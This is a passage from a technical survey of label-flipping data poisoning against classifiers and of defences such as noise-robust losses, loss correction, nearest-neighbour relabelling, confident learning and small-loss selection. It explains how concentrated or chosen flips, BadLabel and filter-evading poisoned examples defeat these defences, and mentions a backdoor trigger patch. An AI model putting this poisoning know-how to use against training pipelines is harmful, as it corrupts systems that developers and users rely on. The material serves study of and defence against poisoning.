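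A network needs more training data when the correct label has only a small lead over the wrong ones. In Rolnick and colleagues' tests, reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST took 2,000 clean labels when ten random labels were added for each, but 10,000 when fifty were added. The whole training set grew from 22,000 to 510,000 examples. They also found that larger batches helped, and suggest that within a batch the gradients from random labels roughly cancel while those from correct labels add up. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

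Their set-up was easier than that of Zhang and colleagues in one way, since adding noise never reduced the number of correct labels. It also reused images, so the same image could appear about a hundred times with different labels, the correct one slightly more often than any other. They checked whether this mattered by training on 2,500 clean labels with noisy labels on either repeated or new images, and the results were almost identical. But MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so this comparison can have covered at most 23 noisy labels per clean one, not the headline ratio of 100.

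### Putting the flips in one place

Rolnick and colleagues assumed that an unknown random process, not an adversary, produced the errors, but one of their tests shows that an adversary should concentrate the wrong labels on particular classes. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, they gradually increased this concentration. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one, then collapsed.

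An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can erase the correct label's lead with far fewer changes. If the flips were spread evenly across all classes and wrong labels in CIFAR-10, the attacker would have to change 45,000 of the 50,000 training labels to make each wrong label as common as the correct one. If the attacker targets only cats and relabels them only as dogs, 2,500 flips (5% of all labels) make "dog" as common as "cat" among the cat images, and one more puts "dog" ahead. If the network then calls every cat a dog, its clean test error rises by up to ten percentage points, twice the flip rate. Targeting part of a class takes even fewer flips. If 500 of the cats are white and look different from the rest, 251 flips give white cats a majority of wrong labels.

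This calculation assumes classes of equal size. In a small class, even a majority of the labels is a tiny part of the data set. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) attacked a network that identifies vehicles by sound from recordings at intersections in Melbourne. The data set has about 9,600 clips in six classes. Cars make up 84.4% of the clips and trucks 2.7%, and the training set contains about 182 truck clips. Dahme picked 48 of these at random and relabelled them as cars. The trained network then classified 95.7% of the truck clips in the test set as cars, up from approximately none before the attack, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

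The 48 flips are 0.5% of the whole data set but 26% of the trucks used for training. The same number of flips scattered at random over all the training clips would have relabelled only one or two trucks. Dahme did not optimize which truck clips to relabel, so the attack's effect came entirely from the choice of class. He also added a small patch to the sound image of each relabelled truck, as a hidden trigger that might later cause the error. The network misclassified the same share of trucks with and without the patch, so the flipped labels were enough to cause the error on their own.

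The damage is also harder to notice when the class is small. If trucks make up 2.7% of the test clips, misclassifying all of them lowers overall accuracy by at most 2.7 points, unless the flips harm other classes too. Dahme considers a drop of this size smaller than the normal variation between training runs. A table of accuracy for each class would show the problem immediately, as long as the test labels are still correct.

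The reported numbers are weak evidence. A network that always answered "car" would score about 84%, so one that scores 87.6% has either learned little about the other vehicles or misses a good many cars. If the clean network had recognised most trucks, the attack should have lowered its accuracy by around two and a half points, but the reported accuracy did not change. Perhaps the clean network was already mistaking trucks for buses or trams, in which case calling them cars instead would not lower accuracy. Label counts alone do not explain why the attacked network calls trucks cars, since 134 of the 182 trucks kept their correct label. But cars outnumber trucks by more than thirty to one, and where the two sound alike, a few dozen extra "car" labels could be enough to make the network answer "car".

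Dahme also tested only one small network, with three random seeds. One of his results, 94.87%, matches 37 out of 39, so the test set probably contains only 39 trucks. His table also lists an attack that flips 192 training trucks, more than the training set contains. The experiment makes it plausible that a few dozen flips can erase a rare class, but 48 is not a reliable estimate of the number needed.

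### Random and chosen flips at the same budget

Dahme did not run 48 random flips for comparison, and such direct comparisons seem much less common for deep networks than for SVMs. Most work on mislabelled images instead varies how often labels are wrong, or which wrong class is assigned, and picks the images at random.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi compared their greedy rule with random flipping on both MLPs and softmax regression, although their proof covers only softmax regression. On standard image benchmarks, flips chosen by the rule lowered accuracy substantially more than the same number of random flips. In some cases, changing 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable.

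Because the budget applies to each round of training, an attacker who picks new flips each round may mislabel many more than 5% of the examples over a whole run. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker without access to the weights could train his own network on the examples he controls and use it to choose his flips, but they discuss this only as a possibility.

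## Noise-robust losses and loss correction when the flips are chosen

A developer who expects some wrong labels can change the training loss without changing the data or the network. A noise-robust loss has the same best classifier whether or not labels flip at random. Loss correction uses the probability of a flip to adjust an ordinary loss so that, on average, it equals the loss on clean labels. The proofs for both methods assume that the flips are random.

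### Losses that add up to a constant

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its sum over all k possible labels is the same constant S for every input and classifier. The 0-1 loss with two classes is symmetric because any prediction is right under one label and wrong under the other, so the two losses add to 1.

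Suppose uniform noise flips each label with probability η, and every wrong label is equally likely. Let R be a classifier's average loss on the correct labels. Its losses under the k − 1 wrong labels then add up to S − R on average, so

noisy loss = (1 − η)R + η(S − R)/(k − 1) = ηS/(k − 1) + (1 − ηk/(k − 1))R.

The term ηS/(k − 1) is the same for every classifier, and the factor in front of R is positive when η is below (k − 1)/k, so the classifier with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss. For two classes and the 0-1 loss, the noisy loss is given by the disagreement formula η + (1 − 2η)e.

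The hinge loss is not symmetric. Its values for the two labels, max(0, 1 − f) and max(0, 1 + f), add up to 2 inside the margin but to 4 at f = 3 and 11 at f = 10. Random flips therefore add a penalty that grows with the classifier's confidence, and training may produce a classifier that misclassifies some points to lower its confidence on others. AdaBoost's exponential loss has the same defect, which is why AdaBoost failed on Long and Servedio's four examples.

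Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. With two classes, the losses for the two possible labels add up to 1.39 if the network gives each class a probability of 0.5, and to 4.62 if it gives one of them 0.99. This sum has no upper limit. Despite this, a very flexible network trained on unlimited data still predicts the most common label for each input, but with limited data the network can lower its loss further by memorizing the wrong labels.

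### What a symmetric loss gives up

Ghosh and colleagues recommend the mean absolute error (MAE) as the loss for neural networks. Up to a constant factor, it equals 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the given label, so its sum over all k possible labels is always k − 1.

MAE is harder to train with than cross-entropy. In each step, cross-entropy changes the score of the labelled class by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class, and MAE changes it by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). When p is 0.01, MAE changes the score by only a hundredth as much as cross-entropy does. This limits the effect of a wrong label when the network is confident in another class. But at the start of training on 100 classes, the network gives every class a probability of about 0.01, so MAE hardly moves it towards the correct labels either.

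Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise called generalized cross-entropy (GCE). *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) defines the loss as (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1. It equals MAE at q = 1 and approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0. Its push is proportional to p^q(1 − p).

| Probability of the labelled class | Cross-entropy | GCE, q = 0.7 | MAE |
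|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

GCE can be close to symmetric when q is below 1, though not exactly so. With ten classes and q = 0.7, its sum over the labels stays between 11.4 and 12.9, while the sum for cross-entropy is at least 23 and has no upper limit.

There are also general ways to make a loss symmetric. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes one that divides the loss by its sum over all labels. Lemire Paquin and colleagues instead subtract its average over all labels. For cross-entropy, this gives the average score of all classes minus the score of the labelled class. This is the unhinged loss, which for two classes amounts to 1 − yf(x), the hinge loss without the cut-off at zero. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases and under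 mild conditions, it is the only convex symmetric loss.

The unhinged loss avoids the problem that made AdaBoost fail. With a penalty on large weights and no constant b, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the training set. For Long and Servedio's four examples with γ = 0.05, the sum is (1.15, 0.15), and these weights classify all four correctly. On average, random flips shrink the sum by a factor of 1 − 2η without changing its direction.

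### A comparison from 2026

*rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, 2026) compares many of these losses on three image datasets, using small networks and averaging over six or seven splits of the data. The paper's own loss has two parameters, β and λ. When β = 0 and λ is between −1 and 0, it is a multiple of GCE with q = −λ. A positive β adds a term that depends on the network's probabilities for all the classes. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

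| Loss | Fashion-MNIST, no flips | Fashion-MNIST, half the labels flipped | CIFAR-10, no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89% | 62% | 68% |
| GCE, q = 0.5 | 89% | 68% | 66% |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 88% | 83% | 56% |
| MAE | 79% | 72% | 10% |
| rSDNet, β = 0.05, λ = −0.8 | 87% | 84% | 66% |

On Fashion-MNIST, GCE with q = 0.7 lowered clean accuracy by about one point but raised accuracy by more than 20 points when half the labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the same setting lowered accuracy by 12 points, and MAE did no better than guessing. Jana and Ghosh's run with β = 0 and λ = −0.8, which is equivalent to GCE with q = 0.8, reached only 19% on clean CIFAR-10. The best q thus depends on the data, and a value slightly too high can drastically reduce accuracy.

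Jana and Ghosh's loss avoided most of this drawback at β = 0.05 and λ = −0.8. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels flipped, it reached 45% accuracy, compared with 41% for GCE with q = 0.7. But this is one of more than twenty settings, and a developer with only corrupt labels would have to find it without a clean test set. Jana and Ghosh recommend β of at most 0.1 and λ between −1 and −0.5, but they had seen the results on clean test images.

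All the label flips in these experiments were uniform. The "adversarial attacks" in the paper's full title change the images' pixels, not their labels. Lemire Paquin and colleagues also tested naturally occurring errors and flips between similar classes, but not flips chosen to do damage.

### Symmetric losses under chosen flips

Ghosh and colleagues extended their theorem to flip rates that vary from one example to another, provided the wrong labels remain evenly spread over the other classes. If the best possible clean loss is ρ and the highest flip rate of any example is η_max, a learner that minimizes a symmetric loss ends up with a clean loss of at most

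ρ / (1 − kη_max/(k − 1)).

With two classes and ρ = 0.05, the limit is 0.25 for η_max = 0.4. For η_max = 0.49 it is 2.5, which does not constrain a loss that can't exceed 1. The formula no longer applies at η_max = 0.5, and an attacker can reach that rate in any region they choose. Flipping most of the labels in one small region violates the condition there, even when only 2% of all labels are wrong. Other noise-robust losses have the same weakness. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* describes "asymmetric" losses that tolerate less regular noise, but only if clean labels outnumber noisy ones.

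In the earlier example of 100 points on a line, the learner minimized the 0-1 loss, which is exactly symmetric, and 20 chosen flips still caused 39 errors.

The unhinged loss can do even worse. We use the eight emails with spam scores of 2, 4, 9 and 10 and legitimate scores of −2, −4, −6 and −10, and again leave out the constant b. The sum of yᵢxᵢ is 47, so the weight is positive and the filter classifies all eight emails correctly. Flipping an email's label subtracts twice the size of its score from the sum. An attacker who flips the emails with scores of 10, −10 and 9 subtracts 58, which leaves −11. The weight is now negative, so the filter misclassifies every email.

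Three flips drawn at random would reverse the filter in only 6 of the 56 possible cases. The attacker's three flips caused eight mistakes, whereas a learner that minimized the number of training mistakes could have made at most six. An unhinged loss gives an extreme example unlimited influence. The theorem for random flips does not reflect this because random flips seldom fall only on the extreme examples.

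With MAE, by contrast, a flipped label far from the boundary hardly changes a network that is already confident about the example. This probably weakens attacks such as ALFA, which often flip examples the original classifier finds easy. But MAE protects the network only if it has learned the correct pattern first. If most labels in a region are wrong from the start of training, the network becomes confident in the wrong class, and the few correct labels then have little effect.

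### Correcting the loss by the flip rate

In 2013 Natarajan and colleagues proposed a correction for two classes that starts from any loss, symmetric or not. They look for a corrected loss whose average over random flips equals the original one. Writing loss(y) for the original loss under label y, the corrected loss must satisfy

(1 − η)·corrected(y) + η·corrected(−y) = loss(y)

for both values of y. These are two equations in two unknowns, and their solution is

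corrected(y) = [(1 − η)·loss(y) − η·loss(−y)] / (1 − 2η).

A correctly classified example exactly on the edge of the margin has a hinge loss of 0 under the correct label and 2 under the wrong one. With η = 0.2, the corrected losses are (0 − 0.4)/0.6 = −0.67 and (1.6 − 0)/0.6 = 2.67. If the label flips with probability 0.2, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.67) + 0.2 × 2.67 = 0, which is the original loss under the correct label.

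Suppose an attacker flips every label in one region that holds 20 of 100 training examples. The overall flip rate is still 0.2, so the developer has set η correctly. A correct classifier has a corrected loss of 2.67 on each example in that region, compared with an uncorrected loss of 2. The table compares this classifier with one that is wrong throughout the region. All the examples lie on the edge of the margin, and the losses are totals over the 100 examples.

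| Classifier | Hinge loss, correct labels | Hinge loss, flipped labels | Corrected loss, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right everywhere | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong in the region | 40 | 0 | −66.7 |

For the correct classifier, the corrected total equals the clean loss. For the other classifier, it is −66.7 instead of 40, so the learner prefers the wrong classifier by an even larger amount than before the correction. If the same 20 flips had been random, the corrected totals would have been close to 0 and 40.

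As long as every score stays inside the margin, the hinge loss is symmetric, and the correction only divides all differences in loss between classifiers by 1 − 2η. This widens the gap without changing which classifier has the lower loss, although it makes the labels count more relative to the penalty on large weights. In this case the correction neither causes the attack's success nor prevents it.

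Outside the margin, the corrected loss falls without limit as the classifier agrees more confidently with its training labels, whether they are right or wrong. At η = 0.2, the corrected loss is −1.33 when yf(x) = 3 and −10.3 when yf(x) = 30. A network that can memorize its labels could therefore keep lowering its corrected loss by becoming more certain of the flipped ones.

The developer also has to know η. If the developer estimates it from the lowest disagreement rate, chosen flips can push the estimate down to zero, as they did on the line of 100 points, and the correction then does nothing.

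### A flip rate for every pair of classes

According to Lemire Paquin and colleagues, Patrini and colleagues extended the correction to several classes using a transition matrix T, whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of class i is labeled j. The "backward" version multiplies the list of losses by the inverse of T. For two classes with equal flip rates, this gives the formula above. The "forward" version instead converts the network's probabilities for the true classes into probabilities for the labels, then applies cross-entropy to those.

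Suppose 40% of cats are labelled "dog" and all dogs are labelled correctly. If a network assigns an image a 99% probability of being a cat, the implied probability of the label "dog" is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99, or about 0.41. If the label is "dog", the corrected loss is 0.90, whereas plain cross-entropy would give 4.6. The corrected loss accounts for the chance that the label is wrong, so this example does little to change the network's prediction.

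Forward correction works even against a deliberate attacker, provided the attacker chooses flips by class alone. In the CIFAR-10 example, relabelling 2,501 cats as dogs makes "dog" the most common label for cat images, which breaks the condition in Ghosh and colleagues' theorem for class-dependent noise. With the correct matrix, forward correction can still recover the cat class, because cat images are labelled "dog" only about half the time, while dog images always are.

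An attacker who looks at the images can avoid this by flipping labels only among the 500 white cats from the same example. If the network matches the label frequencies for each kind of image, the attacker needs 251 flips without correction and 264 with a correction matrix that contains the true average flip rate for cats. The correction adds only 13 flips because it assumes the wrong labels are spread evenly over all 5,000 cats, when they are concentrated in a tenth of them.

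Even those 13 flips depend on the developer knowing the matrix. Patrini and colleagues estimate it by training a network on the corrupt labels and using its predictions for the images that most clearly belong to each class. The clearest cat image would probably be an ordinary one with a correct label, so the estimated flip rate would be close to zero and 251 flips would again be enough. A separate flip rate for each image would solve the problem in principle, but knowing those rates is almost the same as knowing the correct labels.

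### The label-noise-robust SVM

The kernel correction in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* builds on another way to write SVM training, which is to choose the weights αᵢ that maximize

Σ αᵢ − ½ Σ Σ αᵢαⱼ yᵢyⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the double sum runs over all pairs of examples. If every label flips independently with probability μ, the product of two different labels is on average (1 − 2μ)² times the product of the correct ones. The product of a label with itself is always 1. The correction therefore multiplies every kernel value between two different examples by (1 − 2μ)² and leaves the diagonal of the kernel matrix alone. At μ = 0.15 the factor is 0.49.

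The correction spreads the weight over more examples, so a single wrong label has less influence. Take two identical emails with the same label and a kernel value of 1, which share a total weight of 1. In an ordinary SVM, the subtracted term is 0.5 whether one email has all the weight or each has half, so both splits are equally good. With the correction at μ = 0.15, the term is still 0.5 if one email has all the weight but about 0.37 if they share it equally, so training splits the weight between them.

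The correction helped most at high values of C. When C is low, the cap already keeps all the weights small and similar, so the correction changes little.

A developer also cannot choose μ by cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest), because the held-out labels come from the same corrupt source. Cross-validation would favour whichever μ best reproduces the attack. After the attacker flips points 51 to 70 on the line, for example, a threshold of 70 agrees with every held-out label, while the true threshold disagrees with about a fifth of them.

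Spreading weight evenly across examples is a poor defence against coordinated flips. As μ approaches one half, an SVM with an RBF kernel, balanced classes and C of at least 1 gives every example the same weight, and so produces the same classifier as the unhinged loss. An attacker can no longer exploit one dominant support vector, but can still choose which side all the flips push towards. This fits the damage ALFA did to the corrected SVM in 2012. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert gave no figures for that test, but they warned that robust methods that assume random noise may be too optimistic.

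The figures come from *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, which used the correction with μ = 0.15 as a baseline for another defence. The table gives test errors averaged over flip rates from 0% to 30%.

| Data set | C | Random flips, plain SVM | Random flips, corrected SVM | ALFA, plain SVM | ALFA, corrected SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.47 | 0.6% | 5.2% | 14.3% | 17.0% |
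| acoustic | 1,024 | 27.8% | 28.6% | 39.9% | 42.2% |
| ijcnn1 | 64 | 16.8% | 19.6% | 32.0% | 35.1% |
| seismic | 1,024 | 25.5% | 37.0% | 30.9% | 33.4% |
| splice | 1,024 | 24.8% | 30.4% | 29.9% | 34.6% |
| OMNeT (simulated radio signals) | 0.40 | 29.2% | 31.1% | 41.2% | 33.4% |

The corrected SVM did worse than the plain one on all six data sets under random flips, which the correction was designed for, and on five under ALFA. The high values of C on three of the sets did not help it. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, since it kept μ at 0.15 whether none of the labels or nearly a third of them were wrong, and it lists only one C for each data set.

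The one favourable result, on OMNeT, is also doubtful. The paper reports the same average error for the corrected SVM under ALFA and ALFA-tilt: 33.41% on OMNeT and 17.00% on MNIST. The two attacks flip different labels, so agreement to two decimal places suggests a copying error.

### What a bounded loss guarantees

One guarantee does hold for chosen flips, and it needs neither symmetry nor an estimate of η. Suppose the loss on any example lies between 0 and B, and an attacker flips L of n labels. Each flip changes a classifier's average training loss by at most B/n, so L flips change it by at most BL/n. Let g be the best classifier on the clean labels and h the one the learner picks after the attack. Then

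clean loss of h ≤ flipped loss of h + BL/n ≤ flipped loss of g + BL/n ≤ clean loss of g + 2BL/n.

The middle step holds because h has the lowest loss on the flipped labels. The argument does not depend on which labels the attacker flips. With the 0-1 loss, B = 1, which gives the limit of twice the budget.

For other losses, we have to convert the limit on the loss into a limit on mistakes. A network that misclassifies an example gives the true class a probability of at most 0.5, so each mistake has an MAE of at least 0.5. If 10% of the labels are flipped and the best clean loss is close to zero, the average MAE on the correct labels is at most 0.2, and the network misclassifies at most 40% of the training examples. The table shows the same calculation for the remaining losses.

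| Loss | Highest possible loss, B | Lowest loss on a mistake | Most training mistakes after 10% chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| MAE | 1 | 0.50 | 40% |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.55 | 52% |
| GCE, q = 0.5 | 2 | 0.59 | 68% |
| Cross-entropy | none | 0.69 | no limit |

The hinge and unhinged losses have no upper limit either, so this argument gives no guarantee for them. Capping the hinge loss would provide a guarantee, but the capped loss is not convex.

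Random flips do far less damage than these limits allow. In Jana and Ghosh's Fashion-MNIST experiment with q = 0.7, uniformly flipping 10% of the labels lowered test accuracy by less than one percentage point. Chosen flips could do any amount of damage between that and the worst case. The worst case can happen to a learner that minimizes mistakes, as the newsletter example showed, and the best attacks on linear SVMs have done damage close to twice the budget.

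The guarantee also assumes that training finds the classifier with the lowest loss. For the 0-1 loss this can be computationally intractable, which is why practical learners use other losses. Among the losses in the table that gradient methods can minimize, MAE has the strongest guarantee. But Jana and Ghosh's network trained with MAE never exceeded 10% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, where L = 0 and the guarantee allows no extra loss. Lowering q makes GCE easier to train but weakens its guarantee, because B = 1/q rises.

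Even if training succeeds, the guarantee does little for a network that memorizes its labels, because it covers only the training examples.

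## Finding and repairing flipped labels before training

Label sanitization means finding suspicious labels in a training set and removing or changing them before training. Unlike a noise-robust loss, it works with any learning algorithm, because it changes only the training data. But the developer needs some evidence of what each label should be. This evidence usually comes from the labels of similar examples or from a trained model's predictions, and an attacker who chooses which labels to flip can corrupt both.

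### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, proposed relabelling training examples based on their nearest neighbours. For each example, the developer finds the k other examples with the most similar features. If the share of these neighbours with the most common label reaches a cut-off between 0.5 and 1, the example receives that label. Otherwise it keeps its own. The developer can repeat this until no labels change.

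The rule should work against attackers who flip labels far from the boundary, because those examples are surrounded by correctly labelled examples of their true class. With two classes and a cut-off of 0.5, the most common label among an example's neighbours always reaches the cut-off, so the rule gives every example the majority label of its neighbours. Paudice and colleagues used this setting in their main experiment.

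Their attacker flips one label at a time. At each step, he tries flipping each remaining label in turn, retrains the classifier, and measures its loss on a separate clean set. He then keeps the flip that gives the highest loss. Flipping 20 of 100 labels takes 1,810 training runs. They tested the attack on a linear classifier with hinge loss, using three data sets: breast cancer records, the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and the Spambase emails. Each of ten random splits had 100 training examples.

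With 20% of the labels flipped and no defence, the average test error rose by a factor of 2.8 on the cancer records, 6.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on Spambase. With relabelling, the error stayed close to its level without flipped labels on the cancer records and Spambase, and was only slightly higher on MNIST.

This result is weaker than it looks. The defender chose k using 100 trusted examples that the attacker could not alter, the same number as in the training set. A developer with that much trusted data could have trained on it alone. The attacker also chose which labels to flip without accounting for the defence.

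### Flips that outvote their neighbours

Suppose spam arrives in campaigns of four nearly identical emails, and the developer uses k = 3 and a cut-off of 0.5. Each email's three nearest neighbours are then the other three in its campaign. All votes use the labels as the developer received them.

| Labels flipped in the campaign | Neighbours of a flipped email | Neighbours of a correct email | Wrong labels after relabelling |
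|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 spam | 2 spam, 1 legitimate | 0 |
| 2 | 2 spam, 1 legitimate | 1 spam, 2 legitimate | 2 |
| 3 | 1 spam, 2 legitimate | 3 legitimate | 4 |

In a campaign of four labels, the rule repairs a single flip. If two labels are flipped, it repairs both but makes the two correct labels wrong, and repeating the rule swaps the two pairs each time. If three are flipped, it leaves them wrong and makes the fourth wrong too. An attacker who spreads twelve flips over twelve campaigns therefore achieves nothing, but one who puts three flips in each of four campaigns leaves the developer with 16 wrong labels.

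A larger k requires the attacker to flip more labels in one place, but it can also increase his gain. With k = 9 and campaigns of ten emails, six flips produce ten wrong labels. Paudice and colleagues found in tests on the cancer records that larger values of k worked better when many labels were wrong, while smaller values worked slightly better when few or none were. They left coordinated flipping attacks to future work.

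After the attack on points 51 to 70 of the 100-point line, relabelling with a small k can change at most one or two labels near point 70.

At a cut-off of 0.5, each label in the relabelled training set is the prediction of a nearest-neighbour classifier, so attacks on those classifiers are also relevant. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) presents an approximation algorithm, with provable guarantees, for choosing which labels to flip in such an attack.

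### Confident learning

Confident learning, a method by Northcutt and colleagues, uses predicted probabilities instead of neighbours. The developer divides the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so no model is trained on the labels of the examples it predicts.

For each class, the developer then averages the predicted probability of that class over all examples with that label. If images labelled "dog" have an average dog probability of 0.85, the threshold for "dog" is 0.85. An image labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.9 counts as a probable error, but one with a dog probability of 0.6 does not. If an image passes the thresholds of several classes, only the most probable of those classes counts. Separate thresholds allow for classes that are harder to recognise.

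The method's theory assumes class-conditional noise, under which white cats would be mislabeled no more often than other cats. Suppose an attacker relabels 450 of the 500 white cats in CIFAR-10 as dogs, which is 0.9% of all training labels. A model that matches the label frequencies gives every white cat a dog probability of 0.9. If it gives real dogs 0.85 on average, the threshold for "dog" stays at about 0.85, which is below the white cats' 0.9.

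The 450 wrong labels agree with the model's predictions, so they pass the check. The 50 correctly labelled white cats score above the dog threshold, so the developer removes them as errors. Dividing the data into parts does not help, because each part contains about the same proportion of mislabelled white cats.

### Keeping the examples with a low loss

Small-loss selection works during training rather than before it. Networks usually fit correct labels before randomly flipped ones, so the method treats a low loss early in training as a sign that the label is correct.

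Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two networks side by side. In each batch, each network selects the examples on which its loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. The networks start from different random weights and make somewhat different mistakes, so one network's error is less likely to reinforce itself.

DivideMix trains two networks. For each, it fits two bell curves to the losses of all training examples, one for low losses and one for high ones. Examples that probably belong to the low curve keep their labels. The others stay in the training set as unlabelled images, and the networks predict new labels for them. As in Co-teaching, each network uses the division that the other one made.

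A loss filter can remove the wrong examples, as it would on the 100-point line. After the attack flips the labels of points 70 to 89, the learner disagrees only with the correct labels of points 51 to 69. A developer who then dropped the examples with the highest loss would delete these 19 correctly labeled points and keep all 20 flipped ones.

### BadLabel

Zhang and colleagues built BadLabel to exploit the reliance on losses. The attacker first trains a network on the correctly labelled data for 120 epochs (passes through the data), keeping a score for each class of each image. After each epoch, the attacker updates the score by subtracting a multiple of the gradient of the loss with respect to the label. For cross-entropy, this means adding 0.1 × ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class, and then rescaling. A class that the network assigns a low probability throughout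 training ends with a very low score. The attacker then relabels the images with the lowest scores, giving each its lowest-scoring class.

These wrong labels have a very high loss under the original network, so they should be easy to find. They are harder to find once a new network trains on them. The flipped images are clustered, so similar images may receive the same wrong label, which is an easy pattern to learn. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped this way, Zhang and colleagues found that the new network fitted the wrong labels first, and the losses of wrong and correct labels then became almost impossible to tell apart.

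They tested 11 existing methods against BadLabel and more ordinary kinds of noise. The table shows average test accuracy on CIFAR-10 over the last ten epochs for ordinary training, three of these methods and their own defence. ProMix is a more recent selection method.

| Method | Uniform noise, 40% | Instance-dependent noise, 40% | BadLabel, 20% | BadLabel, 40% | BadLabel, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
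| Ordinary training | 64.8% | 74.1% | 75.3% | 55.7% | 35.7% |
| Co-teaching | 84.7% | 73.0% | 79.5% | 55.5% | 13.0% |
| DivideMix | 94.7% | 82.9% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 16.2% |
| ProMix | 96.9% | 91.0% | 94.6% | 44.1% | 21.3% |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.7% | 89.2% | 91.8% | 86.0% | 73.3% |

DivideMix raised accuracy by 30 points under uniform noise but by only two under BadLabel at the same flip rate. When BadLabel flipped 60% of the labels, all three existing methods did much worse than ordinary training, presumably because they kept the wrong labels and discarded the correct ones. At the lowest rate, 20%, ProMix still scored 94.6% under BadLabel, compared with 97.3% under uniform noise, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that BadLabel degrades every method by a large margin is too strong at that rate.

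With ordinary training, the test error was only a little higher than the flip rate, as one would expect if the network learned the wrong labels as real patterns. The worst-case test error for chosen flips is twice the flip rate, so a better attack may exist. The budgets are also very large, since 20% of CIFAR-10 is 10,000 flips, and the attacker has the whole training set with its correct labels.

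Their defence, Robust DivideMix, trains for a few epochs and then shifts each label in the direction that raises its loss. For cross-entropy, this adds −λ ln p to the label's entry for each class, where p is the network's predicted probability for that class and λ sets the size of the shift. With λ = 0.2, a label switches to the least plausible class if the network assigns the given label more than about 148 times the probability of that class. The labels that the network fits most confidently therefore end up with the highest losses, and under BadLabel these are mostly the wrong ones. The method uses the shifted losses to pick a first set of trustworthy labels. It then returns to the ordinary losses and updates the set only when those losses separate clearly into two groups.

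Under ordinary noise, the labels that a network fits most confidently are usually correct, so the same step can hurt. With 80% uniform noise, Robust DivideMix reached 61.0%, while DivideMix reached 81.6%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tuning λ needs improvement. They also computed their flips against ordinary training, so the results do not cover an attacker who prepares for Robust DivideMix.

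### Poisoned examples that pass the filter

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied an attacker who plans for the filters. This attacker adds new examples and chooses both their features and their labels, and so has more power than one who only flips labels. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a linear SVM's test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, despite the filters. Both increases are far more than twice the attacker's share of the data, which is possible because an SVM does not minimise the number of mistakes. None of the older attacks in the comparison got past the filters.

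The five filters remove examples that look unusual. Two use an example's distance from the average of its class, one uses its distance from its nearest neighbours, one uses its loss under a model trained on all the data, and one uses how poorly it fits the main directions of variation in the data.

The attacker can pass the nearest-neighbour filter by putting his examples in a few tight clusters, so that each has close neighbours. For the less sensitive filters, he searches for the most damaging examples that stay within the filters' limits. In one version of the attack, he finds a decoy, which is a classifier with a high test error but a low training loss, and then computes examples that lead the learner to it. He can require these examples to have a low loss under the decoy, so that the loss filter is unlikely to remove them.

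An attacker who only flips labels cannot create clusters like these and has to find them in the existing data. But the last two of the five filters score an example by its features alone, so flipping its label does not change its score. Koh and colleagues observe that anomaly detectors are suited to independent errors, and that a defence against poisoning has to allow for coordinated ones.

### Networks that disagree about an example

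Developers sometimes train on only part of their data to save time. Common selection rules favour examples with a high loss because they seem the most informative, so these rules tend to select mislabelled examples. Keeping only low-loss examples avoids this but leaves mostly easy cases.

Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) proposed a compromise in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*. They train three small networks briefly on the corrupted data and rank all examples by loss in each, from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). A mislabelled example should be among the hardest in all three, while a correctly labelled example near a class boundary should have quite different ranks across the networks.

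Their first score is the variance of the three ranks, and their second is r(1 − r), where r is the average rank. The developer keeps the examples with the highest scores. Ranks of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 give scores of 0.042 and 0.246, while ranks of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 give 0.0001 and 0.02. The two scores differ most on a wrong label that one network happens to fit. With ranks of 1, 1 and 0.5, the variance is 0.056, above the cut-off of about 0.02 in their main setting, so the developer keeps the example. The second score is 0.14, well below its cut-off of about 0.24, so a developer using that score discards the example.

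In the threat model, the attacker can change fewer than half of the labels and wants to lower the final classifier's accuracy. The attacker knows the training set and can train a network on clean data, but does not know the defender's three networks. The defender has no clean data and can only select examples or change how often training uses them.

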